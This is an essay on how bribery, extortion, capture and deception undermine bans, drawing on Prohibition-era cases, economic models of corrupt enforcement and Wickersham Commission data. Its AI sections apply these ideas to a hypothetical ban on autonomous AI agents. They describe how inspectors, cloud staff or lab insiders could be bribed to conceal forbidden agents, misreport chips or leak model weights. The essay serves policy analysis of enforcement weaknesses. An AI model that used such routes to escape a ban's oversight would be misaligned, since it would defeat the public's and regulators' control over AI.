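# Corruption of Enforcers by the Profits of a Banned Trade: Alcohol, Drugs and Autonomous AI Agents

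## Why a ban depends on people who can be bribed

During Prohibition, from 1920 to 1933, the United States banned the making, sale and import of alcoholic drink. Whisky still came in from Canada, some of it through the ferry dock at Detroit, where a man named Scriber worked as a customs inspector. Federal prohibition agents heard that he was helping to bring it in. They hinted to him that they had whisky to bring over, and he took $20 and agreed to let their car through that afternoon. They arrested him the same day, before any whisky had moved. Scriber said that he had meant to seize the car and had kept the money as evidence, but the jury did not believe him. Three federal appeals judges upheld his conviction in *Scriber v. United States* (Sixth Circuit, 1925). They reasoned that the agents had not trapped him, because they had only made the kind of offer that a customs officer might meet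 on any working day. The judges added in a footnote that $20 was no great temptation to a first offence, which seems to express doubt that this was his first.

A ban on a valuable good depends on people in Scriber's position. An enforcer is anyone whose action or report a ban relies on, including private employees as well as police officers, inspectors and politicians. Bootleggers bribed such people in the 1920s, and drug traffickers have bribed them since. A ban on autonomous AI agents, which are computer systems that pursue a goal over many steps without a person approving each one, is hypothetical. It would need inspectors and the help of staff at the companies that own the computers and build the AI, so the question is whether offenders with money could bribe them too.

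### Where the money comes from

A ban removes the lawful sellers of a good but leaves most of the buyers. The remaining sellers face fewer competitors and can charge more. Prohibition profit is the extra income a seller earns because a ban keeps lawful competitors out.

An example with invented figures shows why some of this income goes to enforcers. Suppose a case of whisky would sell for $25 in a lawful shop and sells for $80 under a ban. A smuggler's truckload of a hundred cases is then worth $8,000, of which $5,500 is due to the ban. If an honest inspector would seize one such load in four, he costs the smuggler an average of $2,000 a trip. An inspector who earns $4 a day might look away for $100, which is 25 days' wages to him and a small expense to the smuggler. Honest enforcement elsewhere on the border makes the bribe even more worthwhile for the smuggler, because seizures there keep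 whisky scarce and its price high. A stricter ban can therefore make a corrupt inspector more valuable to smugglers.

The real sums could be very large. Time magazine put the liquor business of William V. Dwyer, a New York importer with 20 ships and 800 men, at some $50 million over the two and a half years before January 1926. That figure is turnover, not profit, and a magazine's figure for an illegal business should be treated with some caution, but even a firm a tenth that size could have bribed many inspectors at Scriber's rate. Federal agents were already being arrested for liquor-law corruption within about a month of the Volstead Act taking effect, according to the Digital Public Library of America.

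### Bribery and the other ways past an enforcer

A bribe is a payment by an offender to an enforcer for not acting, or for acting falsely. Scriber's $20, for example, was for doing nothing while a car drove past him.

Extortion starts with the enforcer, who obtains a payment by threatening action, sometimes against someone innocent, as when a policeman offers not to "find" a bottle in the cellar of a restaurant that has never served alcohol. The economists Polinsky and Shavell (2001), in *Corruption and optimal law enforcement*, use the word only for threats to frame the innocent. The wider sense, which includes threats against the guilty, is more useful for a banned trade, where the person threatened is often guilty of something and so has nobody to complain to. In practice bribery and extortion can be hard to tell apart. According to the Mobile Register's *Teflon Tycoon* (2001), prosecutors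 in Mobile, Alabama, alleged in 1924 that a ring had collected $5 a case to protect bootleggers from raids. Whether that was bribery or extortion depends on who approached whom, and on what happened to bootleggers who refused.

Instead of bribing enforcers, a patient offender can infiltrate the agency with his own people. According to Time, Dwyer bribed prohibition agents and also placed some of his own men in the Coast Guard. The Associated Press reported that at his trial in July 1926, a witness who had served at the Coast Guard base at Cape May, New Jersey, testified that Dwyer had offered to have him transferred to New York. If true, the testimony suggests that Dwyer had some influence over where the government stationed the crews who were supposed to catch him.

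Capture is a lasting condition in which an agency or a government serves those it is meant to restrain, whether or not any payment is illegal. A town council that owes its election to bootleggers' donations is captured even if every donation was lawful. The customs patrol at Detroit may have been close to capture by the end of 1928. *Liquor Smuggling* (1928), a dispatch in New Zealand's Hokitika Guardian, reports that after 14 of the patrol's inspectors were arrested, the United States attorney there said half the liquor from Canada was entering with the connivance of customs men. This was a prosecutor's estimate, made while he was announcing a clean-up.

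In all these cases the enforcer is in some way a party to the offence. Deception is different because it fools an honest inspector. A newspaper photograph headlined *Cow Prints Now Used to Fool the Dry Agents* showed a shoe that a distiller had worn near Hillsboro, Florida. Its sole had wooden blocks cut like hooves, and the agents who found his still saw only cattle tracks around it. The Treasury Department's *Cow Shoes* (1924), a photograph now in the Library of Congress, shows footwear made for the same purpose.

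The distinctions matter because the remedies differ. Better instruments help an honest inspector who might be fooled, but they won't stop one who has agreed to misread them. Higher pay may keep an inspector from taking bribes, but it will do little to change the behavior of a man who joined the service on a smuggler's instructions. The cases also look alike from outside. A load of whisky found in a Detroit cellar doesn't show whether the inspector took money, feared for his job or missed it.

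### Why bribery rarely comes to light

A bribe, unlike a burglary, has no obvious victim to call the police. Polinsky and Shavell point out that both sides gain, since the offender pays less than the fine and the enforcer pockets the money. Both have also committed a crime by making the deal, so each has a reason to keep the other's secret. The loss is spread across the public, and no one person loses enough, or knows enough, to complain.

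Even people who pay bribes unwillingly tend to stay silent. The United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC) attributes this to fear of retaliation, reluctance to fight an established practice, and the victims' own partial responsibility for the crime. Governments also have trouble finding bribes when they look for them. *The Detection of Foreign Bribery* (2017), a study by the OECD body that oversees the treaty against bribing foreign officials in business, reports that after twenty years, half of the treaty's 43 member countries had yet to conclude an enforcement action. Some of those countries may have had few cases to find, or little wish to pursue them, but the OECD names detection as both the first step and the first difficulty.

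The cases from the 1920s came to light in ways that fit this pattern. The people who paid Scriber were government agents. In Mobile, according to the Mobile Register, a lawyer named Percy Kearns tried to bribe a prohibition agent in a hotel room while other agents watched through a peephole, so the agent was presumably working with them. In New York, prohibition agents drew attention by their spending. *'Dry' Agents Dismissed for Suspicious Conduct* reported that investigators from Washington spent months looking into the agents' "reported prosperity" before a round of dismissals, though officials had not confirmed the story when it ran.

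The known cases therefore over-represent offers that an honest officer refused and reported, offers that the government staged, and bribes taken by officers who spent carelessly. A bribe that an enforcer accepts quietly and spends slowly does a ban the most harm and is the least likely to reach a court.

### What an agent ban would forbid, and who would enforce it

An autonomous agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps and acts without a person approving each one. Where a chat service would explain how to move a company's accounts to new software, an agent opens the accounts, writes and runs programs to copy them, reads the error messages and tries again. A person may look only at the result.

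An agent ban is a hypothetical law or treaty that forbids building or running general autonomous agents but leaves narrower AI services legal, such as translation, programs that read X-rays, and chat services that only answer questions. This line would be hard to police. An agent usually consists of a trained AI model and a fairly ordinary program that passes the model's decisions to other software and feeds the results back. The same model on the same machines could therefore power a lawful chat service for some customers and a forbidden agent for others. The Volstead Act drew a similar line when it left industrial and medicinal alcohol legal under permit, so officials had to judge what the permitted alcohol was really for.

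Most published proposals for strict limits on AI would restrict large-scale training or the creation of superintelligence (AI that far outperforms people at nearly everything), rather than agents as such. One example is the draft treaty in MIRI's *Summary*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit organisation in California. An agent ban is a variant of these proposals. It would presumably be enforced in much the same way, but with more difficulty, because inspectors would have to know what a model was doing as well as how large it was.

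Enforcers could try to control compute and model weights. Compute is the specialised chips and data centres needed to train and run large AI models. It is bulky and expensive and uses a lot of electricity, so inspectors can count the chips and visit the data centres. The weights are the file of numbers that makes up a trained model. Anyone who copies that file can run the model wherever there is enough compute.

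An agent ban would rely on three groups of people who have access to one or both:

- Inspectors, who would visit data centres and examine records of use, could warn a company before a visit, report a false count of chips or certify a forbidden agent as a permitted service.
- Cloud providers, the companies that rent out compute, employ staff who could register a customer under a false name or ignore a pattern of use that they were supposed to report.
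- Laboratory insiders, meaning the engineers, security staff and managers of the companies that build AI models, could conceal a forbidden project or copy the weights and pass them to an outsider.

Probably only the inspectors would hold public office. Scriber was charged with accepting a bribe as a public officer, and that kind of charge would not obviously apply to a cloud company's clerk who took a bribe for the same reason. A ban on agents would also create prohibition profit, though perhaps in a different form. A company that secretly ran agents could do cheaply what its law-abiding rivals had to pay people to do, and it might never sell the banned product to anyone. Where a lawful service looks much like a forbidden agent, an inspector could also plausibly extort the provider by threatening to call the service an agent.

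### What each kind of evidence can show

Because so much bribery stays hidden, judging these risks requires combining several kinds of evidence. Researchers can use an economic model to work out when a bribe is profitable and which changes in fines, wages or rewards should make it unprofitable. But the results depend on the model's assumptions and are little help in estimating how often enforcers actually took bribes.

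Government records from Prohibition give names, dates and counts of officers dismissed or prosecuted. UNODC cautions that official figures on corruption tend to measure the justice system's response rather than the amount of corruption. A high number of dismissals in one year may reflect heavy bribery or just a strict commissioner.

Trials and public inquiries give better evidence of how bribery works, since witnesses under questioning explain who paid, how much, through whom and how far up the bribes went. But many of those witnesses are offenders with something to gain or fear. Jazz Age Lawyer's *Rumrunners* describes a smuggling trial in which a former Coast Guard captain, Nicholas Brown, testified for the prosecution that his crew had brought 350 cases of liquor ashore one night. Under cross-examination he said that federal agents had chained him in the freezing hold of a ship, and that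 he had agreed to plead guilty after a week of this. His story about the liquor may well have been true, but a jury would have had reason to doubt it.

The best sources on cause and effect are statistical studies and field experiments that compare officials who face different pay or different chances of an audit. These often cover settings much less extreme than a rich illegal trade. Raw data are also scarce. When UNODC's *Manual on Corruption Surveys* appeared in 2018, few governments had collected figures for the bribery measures in the United Nations' development goals.

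Recent cases of bribed inspectors and technology staff show that bribery is possible even in a modern institution with modern record-keeping. Nobody knows how many similar bribes went unnoticed, so these cases cannot be used to estimate how common bribery is.

Applying evidence from alcohol and drug bans to AI chips and model weights is reasoning by analogy. The strength of the analogy depends on how similar the cases are in the size of the profit, how many people an offender would have to bribe, how often, and whether anyone else could check those people's work. Draft treaties are evidence of what their drafters thought to guard against, but nobody can observe how well a treaty's safeguards resist bribery until governments adopt it.

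## Economic models of bribery between offenders and enforcers

Economists usually start with one enforcer and one bribe. The enforcer compares what he can expect from taking the bribe with what he can expect from refusing it, and takes it if that leaves him better off. Customs officers in the 1920s weighed more than this, but the comparison lets economists calculate the smallest bribe that would tempt a given person, and most of the more elaborate models build on it.

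### When it pays to refuse a bribe

Suppose that an inspector earns a wage w and could earn a lower wage v in his next best job. The difference, w − v, is his wage premium, m. An offender offers him a bribe, b. If he refuses, he has w. If he accepts, there is a probability p that his employer finds out, and then he loses both the job and the bribe and has only v. With probability 1 − p nobody finds out, and he has w + b. On average, accepting is worth

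pv + (1 − p)(w + b)

and he stays honest if w is at least as much. Taking (1 − p)w and pv away from both sides leaves p(w − v) on one side and (1 − p)b on the other. In words, the premium he risks losing has to be worth at least as much as the bribe he hopes to keep. Since w − v is m, dividing by p gives

m ≥ b(1 − p)/p

which is the form that the economist Olken, in *Corruption Lecture*, uses in his teaching at MIT.

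A premium of $800 a year would be very generous for the inspector on $4 a day in the earlier whisky example. Rearranging the condition gives mp/(1 − p) as the largest bribe he would refuse. With this premium, that is about $42 if the chance of detection is 5% and $200 if it is 20%. The smuggler's offer of $100 in that example would therefore tempt him at 5% but not at 20%.

These figures are low because they count only one year's lost premium. An inspector with ten years left to serve would lose about $8,000 if caught, or somewhat less if he gives later years less weight, as most people do. A fine would also raise the figures by adding to that loss.

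| Chance of detection | Largest bribe refused: one year's premium at stake ($800) | Ten years' premium at stake ($8,000) | Ten years' premium and a $5,000 fine at stake ($13,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $8 | $81 | $131 |
| 5% | $42 | $421 | $684 |
| 20% | $200 | $2,000 | $3,250 |

Higher pay deters bribery only when detection is possible but not certain, according to the lecture slides for Syracuse University's *Money and Politics*. If there is no chance of detection, an inspector keeps his wage whether or not he is corrupt, so raising it changes nothing. If detection is certain, no bribe is worth taking, however badly he is paid. When the chance of detection is 1%, higher pay helps very little.

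### How the two sides settle on a price

The smuggler must also gain from the bribe. In the whisky example, an honest inspector costs him $2,000 a trip, so he would pay up to that amount, or a little less if he could be prosecuted for the bribe. If the inspector risks losing ten years' premium and has a 5% chance of being caught, any bribe between $421 and $2,000 leaves both men better off. If the chance is 20%, the lowest bribe the inspector would accept rises to $2,000, which leaves no room for a deal.

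Under Polinsky and Shavell's general rule, an offender and an enforcer can agree on a bribe if the fine the offender would avoid, minus any reward the enforcer would give up by not reporting him, is more than the combined fines for bribery they can expect. Bargaining power determines the size of the bribe within the range both would accept. A smuggler who can choose among several crossings can pay close to the minimum, while an inspector on the only road can ask for much more.

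No court will enforce a bribe, so each side also has to trust the other. The enforcer could come back for a second payment, and the offender could threaten to expose him unless he returns the first. Polinsky and Shavell point out that both sides can avoid these problems by leaving no evidence of the offence or the payment, and that an enforcer who wants more bribes has a reason to keep his word. A regular trade, with the same trucks on the same road every week, therefore suits bribery better than a single shipment.

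A bribe deters offenders less than the fine it replaces because they pay less. In a numerical example by Polinsky and Shavell, the fine is $10,000 and offenders have an 11% chance of detection, so breaking the law costs $1,100 on average. If enforcers have enough bargaining power to take 70% of the fine as a bribe, the average cost falls to $770. Corrupt enforcers can also threaten to frame innocent people, which makes obeying the law more expensive. In the example, an innocent person has a 3.3% chance of having to pay a $7,000 bribe, which costs $231 on average. The extra cost of breaking the law is then only $539, less than half of what the legislature intended. A higher fine would raise the bribe and restore some of the deterrence, but only until the fine equals the offender's entire wealth.

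### Why stricter enforcement can enlarge the bribe

Enforcing a ban on a good also raises its price. Demand is inelastic if purchases fall by a smaller percentage than the price rises. Suppose smugglers sell 1,000 cases a week at $80 each, and a crackdown raises the price by 50%, to $120. If buyers take 20% fewer cases, the smugglers sell 800, and their weekly revenue rises from $80,000 to $96,000. Revenue would have fallen if buyers had cut their purchases by more than a third.

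Not all of the extra $16,000 is available for bribes. Some of it covers lost loads and higher pay for drivers, who face more risk, and if smugglers compete hard, the price may rise only enough to cover these costs. But a smuggler who has bribed the inspector avoids much of the cost and still sells at the higher price. Suppose that honest inspectors now seize one load in two instead of one in four. A load is worth $12,000 at the new price, so an honest inspector costs the smuggler an average of $6,000 a trip, three times as much as before. The inspector whose minimum bribe was $2,000 was just too expensive before the crackdown, but the smuggler can now easily afford him.

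The result depends on demand, because the crackdown would have reduced the smugglers' revenue if buyers had switched to beer or given up drinking. It also depends on the inspectors' own risk of detection staying the same. A government that doubled its seizures and watched its inspectors more closely could raise the minimum bribe they would accept as well as the maximum a smuggler would pay.

### High pay, pensions and rewards

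Much of this work goes back to *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers* (Becker and Stigler, 1974). One remedy it proposes is to pay enforcers a premium large enough that they won't risk losing it by taking bribes. This can be expensive. Under the honesty condition, an inspector with a 5% chance of being caught must have $38,000 of premium at stake to refuse a $2,000 bribe.

Becker and Stigler suggested that the state could recover the cost of the premium by selling the job. As Olken explains, a new officer would pay an entry fee equal to the premium, so that over his career he would earn no more than the market wage. In theory, the state could then save money by auditing very rarely and setting a very high premium. If the chance of detection is 1%, it takes a premium of $198,000 to deter an officer from accepting a $2,000 bribe, and the entry fee would be the same amount.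 Olken objects that a state holding such large fees would be tempted to dismiss officers without cause. An honest applicant would also probably struggle to raise $198,000, and a smuggler might be willing to lend it to him.

A pension that the officer forfeits if he is dismissed for corruption is a more practical form of deposit. It also makes up for a weakness of high pay, which deters an officer less as he nears retirement because he has less of it left to lose. At a 5% chance of detection, an officer in his last year with only $800 of premium left would refuse bribes only up to about $42. If he also stood to lose a pension worth $8,000, he would refuse bribes up to about $463.

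Becker and Stigler also made the more radical proposal of letting private enforcers compete to catch offenders and keep the fines. Garoupa and Klerman, in *Corruption and Private Law Enforcement*, explain why this removes the motive for bribery. If the enforcer's reward equals the fine, he will not accept a bribe smaller than the fine, and no offender will offer a larger one. But the reward should not exceed the fine, because enforcers could then profit by paying people to commit crimes.

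Landes and Posner (1974) objected in *The Private Enforcement of Law* that letting private enforcers keep the fines would lead to too much enforcement. Governments often combine a high fine with a low chance of detection because this deters people cheaply. A high fine would instead encourage private enforcers to catch more people, and the saving would disappear. Landes and Posner also noted that England had relied on bounties and shared fines for centuries before abandoning them during the nineteenth century.

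Rewards can also encourage enforcers to accuse innocent people, which is a more worrying problem for a ban. Polinsky and Shavell extend their example by adding $10,000 fines for bribery and framing, a 10% chance of detecting a bribe and a 6% chance of discovering that an accusation was false. A reward of $8,000 for each offender reported would stop bribery, but any reward above $638 makes it profitable to frame someone, or at least to threaten to, so no single reward prevents both. The best reward in this example is $638, which leaves bribery in place, with bribes of about $7,500. When Polinsky and Shavell assume that enforcers have less bargaining power and fewer chances to frame people, the best reward rises to $9,600, which ends bribery but allows extortion.

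Polinsky and Shavell also reach the odd conclusion that the state should not punish extortion. An enforcer who is afraid to take an innocent person's money will instead frame that person and collect the reward, which is worse for the victim. They accept that this may not hold if framing takes effort or if the enforcer is bluffing, and both seem likely in practice. To frame someone under a ban on alcohol, for example, an officer has to obtain a bottle and hide it in the person's cellar.

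Burlando and Motta (2007), in *Self Reporting reduces corruption in law enforcement*, propose letting offenders confess before any inspection and pay the government a reduced fine, equal to the full fine multiplied by the chance of an inspection. With a $10,000 fine and a one in ten chance of an inspection, confessing would cost $1,000. An offender who confessed would have no reason to bribe an inspector, and the government would not have to pay inspectors bonuses large enough to outbid him. This may work well for pollution, where the factory in their model can buy a permit when it does not install cleaner technology. It suits a ban less well, because a smuggler could confess to every load of whisky and keep trading, and the reduced fine would in effect be a tax.

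Burlando and Motta also show why a government might choose to tolerate bribery. Bribes still deter some offenders, and the bonuses needed to keep inspectors honest may cost more than the fines bring in. Governments therefore have more reason to keep tax and customs officers honest, because these officers collect far more money for them than police officers do.

### Why a harsher penalty for bribery can backfire

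Mookherjee and Png (1995), in *Corruptible Law Enforcers*, found that punishing corrupt inspectors more severely, an alternative to paying rewards, can increase the original offence. They modelled an inspector who chooses how much effort to put into monitoring a factory's pollution. A corrupt inspector has a reason to look for violations, because each one he finds is worth a bribe. If a harsher penalty makes bribes less profitable without ending them, he may look less hard.

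An example with invented figures shows how the factory could benefit. Suppose the inspector finds a violation half the time and takes $600 to ignore it, so polluting costs the factory $300 on average. The government then raises the penalty for taking bribes. The inspector asks for $800 to cover the extra risk, but after allowing for that risk, the bribe is worth less to him than before. He therefore searches less and finds the violation only a quarter of the time. Polluting now costs the factory $200 on average, so it pollutes more.

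Mookherjee and Png conclude that bribes are an inefficient way to make inspectors work and that society should eliminate them. But a penalty for bribery can do harm if it is severe enough to discourage inspectors' effort and too weak to stop the bribes, especially when inspectors have no lawful incentive to find violations.

### Bribes combined with threats

In the models so far, an enforcer who refuses a bribe loses only the bribe. Colombian drug traffickers made judges and officials choose between a bribe and a bullet, a choice known as *plata o plomo* (silver or lead). *Plata o Plomo?* (Dal Bó, Dal Bó and Di Tella, 2006) models a group that can use both bribes and threats. The threats include violence, false prosecutions and smear campaigns in the press.

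Suppose an official would need $1,000 to make up for the risk and bad conscience of doing the group a favour. A group that can only bribe must pay him that amount. If it can also threaten him with harm that he would pay $600 to avoid, a bribe of $400 is enough. He is $600 worse off either way, because he suffers the harm if he refuses and receives $600 too little if he accepts.

A small bribe is poor evidence that an official was easily tempted, since he may have accepted it out of fear. Threats also lower the cost of influence, because a group has to carry them out only against officials who refuse. When the Colombian guerrilla group FARC demanded the resignation of 463 city mayors in June 2002, two mayors were dead and 222 had resigned within two months. When influence costs less, it becomes worthwhile for groups with less at stake, so capture becomes more common.

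Dal Bó and colleagues also expect the quality of officials to fall, because people with good prospects elsewhere will avoid a job that comes with threats. Higher pay could bring some of them back, but it might have to be very high where the threats are violent, and the government might do more good by spending the money on making threats harder to carry out. In *Plata y Plomo*, Pulejo and Querubín (2023) found that higher pay also led to more violence against politicians, because those who were paid more did more to prevent corruption in public contracts and criminal groups retaliated.

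In the model, legal immunity for officials makes corruption safer and so increases capture if groups can only bribe. If groups can also bring false charges, immunity protects honest officials from those charges. Dal Bó and colleagues find that immunity reduces capture where the courts are weak and increases it where they work well.

### Supervisors and second auditors

A government that cannot watch a trader has to rely on its inspector's report. The trader and the inspector both know the truth, and they can gain at the government's expense by agreeing on a false report. Economists call this collusion between the supervisor and the supervised. Polinsky and Shavell cite Tirole (1986) and Kofman and Lawarrée (1993) as examples of work on it. One solution is to pay the inspector at least as much for a true report as the trader would pay him for a false one. Another is to have a second auditor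 re-examine some cases.

The second auditor can check just a sample of cases. If he rechecks one in five at random and always finds the truth, the first inspector has a 20% chance of being caught each time he takes a bribe. If being caught would lose him ten years' premium, he will refuse bribes of up to $2,000. He must not know in advance which cases the auditor will choose, or he will be honest only in those.

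But an offender or a corrupt inspector might bribe the second auditor as well. Suppose the auditor has the same premium at stake as the inspector and the same 20% chance of being caught, so that he too would accept any bribe over $2,000. An inspector he catches stands to lose at least $8,000 and would pay $5,000 for his silence. The inspector now has a one-in-five chance of paying $5,000, or $1,000 on average, and he keeps his job and the original bribe either way. The smallest bribe that tempts him falls from $2,000 to $1,000. The second auditor still helps, but only half as much as an honest one would. Polinsky and Shavell avoid the problem by assuming that those who detect bribery are honest, and they refer to Basu and colleagues (1992) for the case where they are not.

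### When an offender needs several enforcers

An offender often needs more than one enforcer to ignore the offense. Suppose that each enforcer who is offered a bribe independently reports it with probability 20%. If the offender has to approach five enforcers, the chance that none of them reports him is 0.8⁵, or about 33%, so the chance that at least one does is about 67%. Bribing more enforcers also costs more. If five inspectors each want at least $421, the bribes total at least $2,105, which is more than the $2,000 the smuggler would save per trip.

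This protection exists only if the smuggler needs all five inspectors. If any one of them can let the truck through, he only has to find the most willing one, and a sixth inspector gives him one more person to try.

Bribery also depends on how many enforcers have evidence of the offence. Garoupa and Klerman compare two extreme cases. If many enforcers have the evidence, bribing one is futile, because another can prosecute or demand his own bribe. If only one has it, bribing him is enough to avoid prosecution, and bribery is common. Giving several enforcers the same information may therefore prevent more bribery than giving each a separate part of the work.

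The 67% figure also depends on the enforcers deciding independently, and colleagues often do not. If the five inspectors all follow a chief who takes the money and shares it out, only one decision is made, and the chance of exposure falls back to 20%. Inspectors who already take bribes also have good reason not to report an offer, since an investigation might reach them too. If the chance that each one reports falls to 5%, the chance of exposure from approaching all five is only 23%.

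Corruption can sustain itself if an official's chance of detection falls as more of his colleagues become corrupt, a case Olken considers in *Corruption Lecture 2*. If the chance were 20% in a mostly honest office and 5% in a mostly corrupt one, an inspector with ten years' premium at stake would refuse a $1,000 bribe in the honest office and accept it in the corrupt one, although the pay and the rules are the same. A short, intense crackdown might then have a lasting effect if it continued until most of the staff were honest. Dal Bó and colleagues suggest that something similar might work for whole countries where threats keep able people out of government.

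### What the models assume about detection, honesty and loyalty

Applying these results requires a value for p, which is unknown for most enforcers. An enforcer's decision depends on the chance of detection he perceives when he hears the offer, and he may be badly wrong about it. The true chance is no easier to establish, since the 14 customs inspectors arrested at Detroit in 1928 could have been most of the corrupt men in the patrol or only a few of them. The uncertainty matters because, with ten years' premium at stake, the largest bribe refused rises from $81 if p is 1% to $2,000 if p is 20%.

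The chance of detection can also change as officials learn. *Corruption in Developing Countries* (Olken and Pande, 2012) reviews the evidence and finds that corruption responds to incentives, as the theory predicts, but that the effects of anti-corruption policies often fade as officials find other strategies. An audit that catches one bribe in five this year may well catch fewer next year.

Economists can add honesty to the model, but they have no easy way to measure it. The Syracuse University slides include a "dishonesty cost", which is how bad a person feels about taking a bribe and getting away with it. It raises the bribe he requires by the same amount. An inspector who would refuse up to $421 on financial grounds, and who would pay $500 to avoid the guilt, refuses anything up to $921. Dal Bó and colleagues allow for some officials who never accept bribes. Either assumption could be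 realistic, but an offender who can choose whom to approach will look for the people who feel the least guilt.

Loyalty can work for or against a ban. An officer devoted to his service may turn down any sum, while one who is related to the offender or shares his cause may help him for nothing. Loyalty among colleagues is harder to classify because it often has nothing to do with money. Officers who would never take a bribe may still refuse to report a friend who does, which makes everyone they work with less likely to be caught.

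## What government records show about corruption during American Prohibition

The fullest official account of bribery under Prohibition is the Wickersham Commission's *Report on the Enforcement of the Prohibition Laws of the United States* (1931). President Hoover appointed its eleven members in 1929, with former attorney general George Wickersham as chairman. Federal officials gave the commission personnel figures for all of the 1920s, which provide a rough count of the federal enforcers who lost their jobs for dishonesty.

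### Dismissals from the prohibition service

The prohibition service, which enforced the ban, was part of the Treasury for most of the decade. It made 17,972 appointments between the start of Prohibition and 30 June 1930, according to the Wickersham Commission's *The Bureau of Prohibition Act, 1927*, a chapter of the same report. By that date, 11,982 people had left with a clean record, and the service had dismissed another 1,604 for cause, or about one appointee in eleven. The remaining 4,386 matches the number then on the payroll, so the totals at least agree with one another.

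Dismissal for cause covered bribery, extortion, theft, conspiracy, forgery, perjury, false records, breaches of the liquor law itself, and anything else that left a stigma on the employee's record. The total therefore combines agents who stole from the office with agents who sold protection to breweries. It also includes clerks and administrators, who made up about a third of the staff in 1930, and many of them probably had little to offer in return for a bribe.

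| Year to 30 June | Employees at end of year | Dismissed for cause | Dismissals per 100 employees | Turnover of enforcement staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1920 | 2,239 | 30 | 1.3 | 16% |
| 1921 | 2,285 | 194 | 8.5 | 96% |
| 1922 | 3,573 | 158 | 4.4 | 50% |
| 1923 | 3,288 | 197 | 6.0 | 48% |
| 1924 | 3,261 | 159 | 4.9 | 28% |
| 1925 | 3,564 | 182 | 5.1 | 24% |
| 1926 | 3,390 | 108 | 3.2 | 50% |
| 1927 | 3,981 | 196 | 4.9 | 38% |
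| 1928 | 3,846 | 197 | 5.1 | 34% |
| 1929 | 4,325 | 98 | 2.3 | 31% |
| 1930 | 4,386 | 85 | 1.9 | 23% |

The Commission warned that these figures understate the offences. They include only discovered cases that the employee admitted or the service could prove, and the Commission thought it impossible to say what proportion of all offences those were. An agent who resigned as soon as his superiors grew suspicious would presumably be among the 11,982 who left with a clean record. The figures also exclude the customs service and the Coast Guard, so Scriber and the 14 Detroit inspectors are not in them.

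Few of the dismissed employees went to prison. Lincoln Andrews, a retired army general, took charge of prohibition enforcement, customs and the Coast Guard in 1925. The Wickersham Commission's *History of Prohibition Enforcement Before the Bureau of Prohibition Act 1927* records his report that the service had removed 875 employees for cause by February 1926. Over almost the same period, the courts convicted 148 of the service's staff, some of them only of drunkenness or disorderly conduct, so at most about one in six of the dismissed employees was also convicted. Even the number of proved cases is uncertain, because Andrews's figure conflicts with the yearly table, which shows 920 dismissals by June 1925.

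### Low pay, short careers and political appointments

In July 1920 the service had 943 agents, and 839 of them earned between $1,200 and $2,000 a year. The Commission considered these salaries too low to attract good candidates. By 1930 a new agent started at $2,300 a year and could rise to $2,800. Members of the customs border patrol earned $2,100 a year, and an enlisted man in the Coast Guard received $36 a month plus his uniform, food and lodging.

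Turnover among enforcement staff averaged about 40% a year from 1920 to 1930, which at a steady rate would mean a typical stay of two and a half years. In the economic models, enforcers refuse bribes partly because they have years of good pay to lose, but few prohibition agents could expect years of good pay.

Politicians chose many of the prohibition agents. The National Prohibition Act, or Volstead Act, let the Treasury appoint agents without the competitive examinations that applied to most federal jobs. Party leaders used the posts to reward supporters, and temperance organisations pushed their own candidates. Between 1921 and 1925, 184 men held the service's 48 state director posts, for an average of roughly a year each. Above them, five men in succession held the Treasury post responsible for prohibition between January 1920 and April 1925, and it was vacant for eight months.

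The Wickersham Commission thought that a force recruited in this way was "conducive to bribery and official indifference to enforcement". An agent who owed his job to a politician could not easily raid that politician's friends, and a director who expected to be gone within a year had little time to learn which of his agents were dishonest. Politicians also interfered in the daily work of the service. The Commission thought their motive was plain, because anyone who could decide which bootleggers the agents left alone could raise very large sums for his party.

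### How industrial alcohol permits supplied the bootleggers

By 1926, smuggling was no longer the largest part of the illegal liquor trade. Andrews told a Senate committee that the main source of bootleg liquor was industrial alcohol, which firms could legally obtain with a federal permit. He had only 280 men to patrol both land borders and expected to increase the force to about 1,500. He thought the larger force would stop the smuggling but would not greatly reduce the amount of liquor in the country.

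A firm with a permit to make hair tonic could draw alcohol from a lawful plant and pass it to bootleggers. Much of this alcohol was denatured, meaning the producer had added poison to make it undrinkable, and the bootleggers redistilled it to remove the poison. In Philadelphia, a centre of the chemical industry, makers of perfumes, medicines and barbers' supplies received about 430,000 gallons a month, according to the Encyclopedia of Greater Philadelphia. Many of them ran "coverup houses", which posed as ordinary businesses while selling the alcohol to drinkers. Investigators found a record of 500 gallons of "hair oil" going to a town of fifty people.

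An official who controlled permits had more to sell than an inspector at a ferry dock. Scriber could let one car through, but a permit provided lawful papers for a whole stream of deliveries. Permit holders could sometimes protect their permits without bribing the official. The Wickersham Commission found that when officials tried to revoke a permit that a firm had abused, the firm often turned to local politicians, whose pressure slowed or stopped the case. Even an honest official could be misled about what a permit holder was doing, just as an inspector enforcing a ban on AI agents could be misled about what an AI service does.

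The amount of industrial alcohol released in Philadelphia doubled from five million gallons in 1924 to ten million in 1928. A grand jury that examined the trade in 1928 found that over a million gallons of drinkable liquor had reached the city within a few months, and that much of it had started as denatured alcohol. Some of the increase in industrial alcohol may have been legitimate business.

### What bootleggers paid the Philadelphia police

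This grand jury produced some of the best local evidence of the period. It began work in August 1928 after the gangland murders of Hugh McLoon, a saloon keeper, and Daniel O'Leary, a gangster. District Attorney John Monaghan led the investigation, and many truck drivers, brewery bosses and alcohol dealers soon gave evidence about the liquor trade. Without the murders, the payments to the police might have stayed secret for longer.

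Some of the evidence came from the bootleggers' own accounts. Investigators found three wheelbarrow loads of them in the former offices of Max Hoff, a boxing promoter whom Monaghan called the "King of the Bootleggers". The business had posed there as an investment company. Time's *Corruption* (1928) reported that, according to these accounts, a single distilling plant spent $29,400 on bribing the police in five months. One police official received $800 a month, and another $10,000 in one month. Accounts that a business keeps for its own use are in some ways better evidence than the testimony of a bootlegger who hopes for a lighter sentence. But they show only what the business paid out, and the man who delivered the money could have kept some of it.

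Senior police officers in the city earned between $1,500 and $2,500 a year, so $800 a month, or $9,600 a year, was nearly four times the highest of these salaries. Under the honesty condition, an officer who stood to lose a year's salary of $2,500 would refuse that income only if his chance of detection that year was at least about 80%.

The grand jury also looked at what the officers owned. Twenty-four senior officers had accumulated $750,000 between them, according to the Encyclopedia of Greater Philadelphia's *Prohibition*. That averages about $31,000 each, more than twelve years' pay for even the best paid. After hearing 748 witnesses, the grand jury declared 138 officers unfit for service. It did not indict Hoff or any other leading bootlegger.

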